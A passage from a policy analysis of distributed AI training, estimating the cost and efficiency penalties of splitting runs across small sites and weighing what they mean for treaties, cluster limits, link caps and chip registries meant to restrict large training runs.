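Small facilities also cost more to run per chip. Operators measure electricity overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), a facility's total electricity use divided by its computers' use. At a PUE of 1.5, cooling and power losses account for half as much electricity as the computers use.

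Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports an average PUE of 1.52 per facility in its annual survey of operators, or 1.36 when facilities are weighted by capacity. The 2023 figures were 1.58 and 1.47, according to Davis's *Large data centers are mostly more efficient, analysis confirms* (2024), so the advantage of size has grown.

*Mapping PUE trends by data center region, age and size* (Dietrich and Donnellan, 2025) found a PUE below 1.5 at 37 per cent of sites that draw less than 1 megawatt, compared with 67 per cent of sites above 20 megawatts. Small sites need proportionally more energy for cooling, often rely on older designs and struggle to attract qualified staff. Upgrades save them too little energy to pay off.

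Part of the gap reflects the age of existing small sites, and a developer building new ones could use modern equipment. But the gap between small sites and AI data centres is wider. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that American facilities serving AI equipment had an average PUE of 1.145 in 2024, compared with 1.45 for all American data centres.

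Even a large difference in PUE adds little to the total cost, because chips cost so much more than electricity. Epoch AI estimates that a typical 1-gigawatt AI data centre in the United States costs $8.5 million per megawatt a year, including a yearly share of the cost of the buildings and servers. Epoch assumes electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, a PUE of 1.14 and computers that draw 71 per cent of their maximum power on average. Electricity then costs about $590,000 per megawatt a year, or 7 per cent of the total. Raising the PUE to 1.52 would add about $200,000, a little over 2 per cent.

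### Staff, travel, spare parts and connections

According to *The people challenge*, a forecast of data-centre staffing by Ascierto, Brown and colleagues (2021), every data centre needs an electrician and a hardware technician, whatever its size, although one person may fill several roles. Keeping one person on site at all hours takes 4.2 full-time employees, because a week has 168 hours and each employee works 40. At an assumed $100,000 per employee, that costs $420,000 a year. On Epoch AI's figures, this would add about 5 per cent to the cost of a 1-megawatt site and 0.5 per cent to that of a 10-megawatt site.

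The forecast assumes that operators support the smallest data centres, below about 5,000 square feet, mostly remotely, but technicians would still have to visit. One visit a month to each of 1,000 sites comes to about 3,300 visits during a 100-day run, compared with 33 for 10 sites. If a technician could make two visits a day, the 1,000 sites would need about 23 technicians. Their wages and travel would cost little compared with the chips, but the developer would have to find and coordinate them.

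Spare parts are harder to share between sites. Suppose each of 1,000 sites has an average of 0.5 failures that need a new part during the run. Two spares at every site, or 2,000 in all, would give each site a 98.6 per cent chance of having enough, so about 14 sites would run short. One large site with the same equipment would expect 500 failures, and about 550 spares would give it the same chance of having enough. The developer could instead send parts from a central store. If they took three days to arrive, each site would lose an average of 1.5 days out of 100, provided that the other sites could continue without it.

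Networking adds little to the cost if the sites use ordinary connections, but links fast enough for lockstep training could cost almost as much as building a small site. Electricity connections may be a bigger obstacle. In *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers*, Lorica (2026) asks whether forty 25-megawatt sites could replace one 1-gigawatt campus. In one simulation of San Francisco, two AI sites totalling 11 megawatts overloaded a transformer. In another, a 25-megawatt site near Houston had spare grid capacity at night but almost none on summer afternoons. Half of 55 utility pricing plans already treated customers of 25 megawatts or less as large. Each small site may also need its own backup generators, air permits and noise controls.

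Epoch AI's earlier model of a 100-megawatt data centre gave an annual cost of $10.8 million per megawatt, 27 per cent more than its newer model gives for 1 gigawatt. The newer model also assumes different servers and updated prices, so size explains only part of the difference, and neither model describes a very small site. Adding 10 to 30 per cent to the cost of small facilities seems reasonable, but that range is a judgement. Even 30 per cent is smaller than the uncertainty about compression alone.

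### What the penalty costs

Based on Epoch AI's figures, 100 megawatts of computing equipment costs about $850 million a year, so a 100-day run at one site would cost about $230 million. The table multiplies the figures for that run by the total penalties, leaving out the allowance for small facilities.

| Case | Total penalty | Cost | Days with the same number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 1 | $230 million | 100 |
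| 10 sites, low | 1.8 | $420 million | 180 |
| 10 sites, high | 9 | $2.1 billion | 900 |
| 1,000 sites, low | 4.2 | $980 million | 420 |
| 1,000 sites, high | 47 | $11 billion | 4,700 |

These costs apply if the developer can reuse the equipment after the run or rents it only for the run. A developer who had to buy everything for a single run would pay much more upfront. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a 1-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. At the same cost per megawatt, 100 megawatts of capacity would cost $3.8 billion to build and equip but only about $25 million to operate for 100 days.

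For a developer who already owns the chips, a longer run therefore looks cheaper than buying more equipment. Doubling the length of the run would add $25 million, while doubling the equipment to finish on schedule would add $3.8 billion. However, a longer run keeps the chips from other work and uses up more of their life. Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers last five years on average, and mention reports of one to three years in some deployments. A 900-day run would use up about half of a five-year life.

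Buying more chips also has a drawback if they go to new sites, each with its own replica, because the penalty rises with the number of replicas. Adding chips to existing sites leaves that number unchanged. Under Charles and colleagues' single formula, doubling the replicas multiplies the penalty by about 1.18, so twice as many sites would finish the run only about 1.7 times as fast. To offset a penalty of 4.2 entirely with new sites of the same size, the developer would need 6.7 times as many sites, rather than 4.2 times.

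### When a slow run stops being worthwhile

A developer cannot stretch a run indefinitely, because chips and training methods keep improving. At some point, it would finish sooner by waiting for better ones and starting later. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a simple calculation:

1. The computing a fixed budget can buy grows by a factor of e^(g × t) after t years, where g is the rate of progress.
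2. A run that starts at time S and must end at a deadline T has T − S years to compute.
3. Its total output is therefore proportional to e^(g × S) × (T − S).
4. This is largest when T − S = 1/g.

Starting a day later makes each remaining day slightly more productive but leaves one fewer day. If the run is longer than 1/g years, the gain from waiting is larger than the loss.

The limit on a training run's useful length depends on which kinds of progress are counted. With the growth rates that Sevilla and colleagues used in 2022, the limit was 3.6 years counting only better hardware and 1.2 years counting better algorithms too. It fell to 6.5 months when they also assumed that budgets would rise and that the developer could not add chips during a run. In May 2026 they added a case in which budgets rise and the developer can add new chips during the run, and the limit was 10.2 months.

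Epoch AI has since updated the rates, estimating that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and that the computing a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year. Adding the logarithms gives g = 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40, so the limit, 1/g, is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The plausible range is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The same reasoning shows when a dispersed run should start, assuming the developer wants the result as early as possible and has the same chip budget whenever the run begins. The table uses the updated rates and the run lengths from the cost table.

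| Case | Days if the run starts now | Best wait | Length of the later run | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 sites, low | 180 | none | 180 | 180 |
| 1,000 sites, low | 420 | 124 | 261 | 385 |
| 10 sites, high | 900 | 323 | 261 | 584 |
| 1,000 sites, high | 4,700 | 754 | 261 | 1,015 |

A developer could therefore accept a penalty of up to about 2.6 on a 100-day run and let the run take longer, because 261 days is the longest run worth starting. At a penalty of 4.2, waiting to start saves only about a month, so starting immediately would be a small mistake. At 9 or more, the developer would do much better to wait or buy more chips.

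That slack depends on the single-site run being short. Epoch AI finds that training times for frontier models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and expects them to reach the limit around 2027. A developer trying to match a run that already takes eight months would have almost no spare time and would have to make up for nearly all of the efficiency loss with extra chips.

The limit would be longer, at about 11 months, for a developer that had already bought its chips and could not replace them, because it would gain only from better algorithms. If it also had no access to other groups' new methods and its own algorithmic progress was 1.5-fold a year, the limit would be about two and a half years. A slow run could therefore be more worthwhile for a secret project than for a company.

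The theory works better as an upper limit on a run's length than as a description of what developers do. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* argues that two of the theory's assumptions are false and that data on past runs do not support its account of how researchers choose how long to train. But the post also found that past runs were consistent with all but the shortest of the calculated limits. In a comment on the post, a member of Epoch AI defended the theory as an upper bound but acknowledged that other considerations also affect how long developers train.

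This calculation leaves out the cost of delay. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million, or over 5 per cent of its lifetime value. A penalty of 1.8 would cut the useful output of the same chips by 44 per cent, so a company waiting for power at a large site would usually do better to wait a year than to train at that penalty for the data centre's whole life. The Carnegie estimate does not include what the company might lose to a competitor who finished first.

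### Outside estimates

Few researchers have estimated the whole penalty. Epoch AI's figures cover only the number of replicas and leave out losses from long intervals, compression and small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a simulation study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP over ordinary broadband would need about three times the hardware spending of a centralised run, with costs rising steeply at larger scales. This estimate falls between the low totals of 1.8 for 10 sites and 4.2 for 1,000 sites.

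These estimates all rely heavily on Charles and colleagues' experiments with at most eight replicas, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. New experiments between distant sites could provide a more independent check, but their results so far disagree. Lorica contrasts Core Automation's run across two continents, which did slightly better than its baseline, with an experiment across three supercomputers, which produced a worse model than centralised training. The two experiments used different models and methods, so comparing them does not show which result a larger run would resemble.

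## What the penalty means for agreements that limit training

If splitting a run is expensive enough, a limit on AI training might hold even where inspectors cannot see every site. Rahman, whose simulation put the extra hardware spending at about threefold, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to agree on such a limit. The protection the penalty gives depends on what the limit covers, and the rules can make the penalty larger or smaller.

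### Limits on runs and limits on clusters

Some rules apply to the total compute of a training run. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that regulators rely on developers' own figures and cannot check them independently. A 2023 order by the United States government also covered clusters. Cloud companies had to report any cluster that exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s, and had links faster than 100 gigabits per second. The government revoked the order in January 2025.

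The proposed international agreements are stricter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring inspectors' approval for runs above 10²². *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares this with three other proposals, one of which would ban runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁷.

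Scher and colleagues would also require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and have it monitored. They calculate that 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a single unregistered cluster could hardly break the ban. If many clusters could train together, though, the time would fall as their number grew, and only the efficiency penalty would limit the gain. The draft therefore forbids unregistered clusters from working together, but that rule is harder to check than a ban on large buildings.

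*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a plan for verifying limits on training, noted that training over slow links might be possible, though substantially slower and more expensive. If such training became practical, the paper warned, regulators might need a different approach, such as searching for undeclared data centres or controlling fast network switches.

### The argument that dispersal defeats itself

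The case for relying on the penalty has four steps:

1. Inspectors can find large sites, so a hidden run must use small ones.
2. Training across small sites wastes compute.
3. The developer must make up for the waste with more chips, staff and time.
4. More chips, staff and time make the run more expensive and more likely to be discovered.

The claim that a hidden run must use small sites is strongest for private developers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not completely rule out even fairly large sites if the owner were determined to hide them. Governments have more means to hide sites than companies do, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats governments as the main threat to an agreement. A government that needed only ten sites would also face a much smaller penalty than a developer with a thousand, with low estimates of 1.8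 and 4.2 respectively.

Better optimisers have sharply cut the waste from small sites in small tests, and reinforcement learning may have almost no penalty. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that once a strong base model exists, a FLOP spent on reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning, improves it far more than a FLOP spent on further pretraining. The kind of training that may lose least from being split across sites is therefore also the kind that can improve a model most per FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the threshold for banning further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP, ten times lower than for new models, partly because nobody can recall published models.

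The extra cost of splitting a run deters only developers who cannot afford it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a run split among 20 data centres at 30 per cent extra cost, which it describes as well within a government's budget. The low estimate for ten sites is 80 per cent, but many governments could still afford that for a 100-megawatt run.

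How much the penalty hinders forbidden training also depends on where the limit is set. Volunteer runs have stayed at least 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs, which is reassuring if the ban begins at 10²⁷ FLOP. But training Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly half the amount Scher and colleagues would prohibit. Under a limit that low, a forbidden run could be far below the frontier, so the difficulty of reaching frontier scale gives no protection.

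MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that a hidden run under its proposed rules would need tens of thousands of sites. Technicians would have to visit each site, and any technician might report it. If each site had a one in a thousand chance of being discovered during the run, the chance that inspectors would find at least one would be about 1 per cent with ten sites and 63 per cent with a thousand.

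That calculation assumes that small sites are as easy to find as large ones. If the risk of discovery at each site fell a hundredfold when the developer went from ten sites to a thousand, the total risk would stay at about 1 per cent. Nobody has measured how quickly the risk falls as sites get smaller. Discovering one site might not expose the others, although MIRI expects inspections to turn up evidence linking them. Discovery deters a developer only if other governments respond to it, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse whether they would.

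### How the rules set the penalty

The penalty depends partly on the size ceiling for unregistered clusters. Lowering the ceiling forces a hidden run to use more sites, which usually means more replicas. Charles and colleagues' single formula gives a rough estimate of the effect, assuming that every site trains its own replica and the deadline stays the same. Halving the ceiling would require about 2.5 times as many sites and 1.24 times as many chips. Cutting it to a tenth would require about 20 times as many sites and twice as many chips.

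A ceiling on memory limits the size of the model that a site can train. A developer whose sites could not hold the model it wanted would have to overtrain a smaller one or divide the larger one among sites. The lower the ceiling, the more compute overtraining wastes, and below a certain model size, training on more text cannot make up for the missing parameters.

The original draft by Scher and colleagues capped a cluster's computing power and link speed but not its memory. MIRI has since added a memory ceiling of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. In MIRI's simulator, the ceiling nearly doubles the cost of a hidden frontier-scale run and requires five times as many sites. Five times as many replicas would raise the cost by a factor of about 1.5 under Charles and colleagues' formula, so the smaller memory at each site could plausibly explain the rest of the increase. The two estimates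 are not independent, because both extrapolate from published small-scale experiments.

Lowering the ceiling would make a hidden run less efficient, but it would also bring more owners under the rules and give inspectors many more small clusters to track. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would have to register anything under a ceiling of 16. Scher and colleagues suggest that the ceiling might have to fall to eight, but they chose 16 partly because lower limits would be increasingly hard to enforce. Barnett also warns that a lower ceiling would make chip tracking more intrusive.

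Governments could also try to stop the penalty from falling. The regime Barnett describes would restrict research on distributed training, along with research that makes AI more capable in general. These restrictions would not affect methods already published, including DiLoCo and its successors, and they would meet resistance. Dean Ball argued in 2024, in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, that nearly everyone in AI research gains from better methods for distributed training. Large companies want to combine their data centres, universities want to pool their few chips, and Chinese developers want to make the most of limited supplies.

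### Limits on links between machines

Rules that limit the links between machines are the most vulnerable to progress in low-communication training. Scher and colleagues count machines as one cluster if the links between them exceed 25 gigabits per second in total. They chose this figure because it exceeds the speed of internet connections outside data centres, so ordinary users would not break the rule by accident.

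The limit would seriously hinder training a large model across sites that synchronize at every step. But in Charles and colleagues' simulation of a 405-billion-parameter model, sites that exchanged results every 100 steps needed only 2 gigabits per second to keep their chips busy half the time. Regulators could not lower the limit that far without covering many ordinary business connections.

Limits on links between chips could still work inside monitored data centres, where inspectors might want to let companies use existing models but not train new ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two designs. In one, manufacturers build chips into fixed groups, called pods, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links outside it. In the other, they build in an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or on the bandwidth between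 them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates how much room there is between the two uses, based on a pod of 128 H100s and Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3:

| Use of the pod | Bandwidth needed in one direction |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data-parallel training | about 1 terabit per second |
| Training with 100 times fewer exchanges, each 100 times smaller | about 105 megabits per second |
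| Reading and writing text with a finished model | about 0.7 megabits per second |

Ordinary training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as using the model, and the low-communication methods cut that to about 150 times. The proposed limit of 1 megabit per second would still make training with those methods roughly 100 times slower. It would also slow pipeline parallelism between pods to about 12 tokens per second for a hypothetical very deep model, or 1,250 with 100-fold compression. Meta's run processed about 2.6 million tokens per second.

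The middle row assumes that the two savings add no compute penalty, but the experiments suggest that they do. In the closest test by Sarfi and colleagues, a similar reduction in traffic came with a compute penalty of about 11 on a small model. A limit on links may therefore be stronger than the estimate implies, although larger models will probably lose less.

The limit also hinders legitimate users. Loading the 405-billion-parameter model into a pod at 1 megabit per second would take about 75 days, so inspectors would sometimes have to allow faster transfers. The limit would do little to slow the generation of attempts in reinforcement learning, since that is much the same work as ordinary use of a model.

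### Why a high penalty helps a chip registry

A registry records who holds each AI chip and where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten separate the tasks of monitoring known sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden sites. Hidden sites are harder to find when they are smaller, but tracking new chips works much the same for sites of any size because inspectors can follow each chip from the factory. There are also few factories to watch. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

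*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also prefers tracking chips to tracking data centres. It notes that more than 80 per cent of data centre electricity went to non-AI work, so a register of data centres would lead inspectors to many irrelevant facilities, some of them secret.

No registry would be complete, and the penalty determines how much the missing chips matter. The table applies the penalties estimated earlier to a run that would need 10,000 chips at one site, assuming the hidden run must finish in the same time. The last column shows how many chips at one site would match a million missing chips if one developer held them all.

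| Total penalty | Missing chips needed to match 10,000 at one site | Single-site value of a million missing chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 1.8 (10 sites, low) | 18,000 | 560,000 |
| 4.2 (1,000 sites, low) | 42,000 | 240,000 |
| 47 (1,000 sites, high) | 470,000 | 21,000 |

A high penalty gives inspectors a margin for error. At a penalty of 4.2, matching the 10,000-chip run on time would take 42,000 chips, so inspectors could lose track of 40,000 and still be confident that nobody had done it. If better methods cut the penalty to 1.8, 18,000 chips would be enough, and inspectors would have to find more than half of the missing 40,000 to be as confident. A registry would be of some use even at a penalty of 1, when splitting chips across sites loses no efficiency, because the run would still need 10,000 chips.

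Present records fall well short of that standard. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could name the owners of about 78 per cent of 20.2 million leading AI chips. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster, and no single developer is likely to hold them all. But even at a penalty of 4.2, a million chips would be equivalent to about 240,000, more than the 100,000 that Barnett gives as the upper end of the scale for a frontier model. Tracing the missing chips would therefore strengthen an agreement more than any likely rise in the penalty.

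Agreements that limit training would also become easier to enforce over time if governments tracked all new chip production, because untracked chips would age and break without being replaced. A developer that made up for the penalty with longer training runs would wear out its chips sooner.

### Where the analysts disagree

In Transformer's 2025 article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz see little near-term danger. They argue that only around a dozen companies own enough chips for a frontier model, however many buildings hold them, so governments have few companies to watch. They also expect dispersed sites to need large fibre networks, whose construction would be easy to see. This second point applies much less to methods that synchronise rarely than to lockstep training. Transformer warns that reinforcement learning could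 weaken the argument. Epoch AI similarly does not expect volunteer projects to catch up with the frontier this decade.

Ball argues against compute thresholds as lasting policy, partly because the efficiency loss from splitting training across sites is shrinking. His main example is a rule requiring cloud companies to check the identity of customers who use more than a set amount of compute, which depends on one company being able to see the whole run. He has other objections to thresholds, including how quickly a fixed number goes out of date, and he considers training on millions of home computers unlikely.

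Kryś and colleagues share the worry about rules built on large clusters, and add that a run without central control might leave governments with no one they could order to stop it. But they expect the amount of compute to matter as much as before, because low-communication methods change where chips can be located but do not remove the need for them. They therefore support keeping export controls and suggest extending them to chip memory and to the networking equipment inside machines.

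MIRI's researchers accept that dispersed training threatens limits on clusters, so they propose tighter limits backed by chip tracking, whistleblowers and inspections. Much of their disagreement with Transformer's experts comes from a difference in aims. Heim and Pilz ask whether governments can keep track of the most capable developers, whereas MIRI wants to stop anyone from crossing a fixed threshold.

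A fixed compute limit becomes less effective as algorithms improve, regardless of the penalty. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, progress would offset a 4.2-fold penalty in about 16 months and a 1.8-fold penalty in about six. If restrictions on research slowed progress to 1.5-fold a year, offsetting the larger penalty would take about three and a half years.
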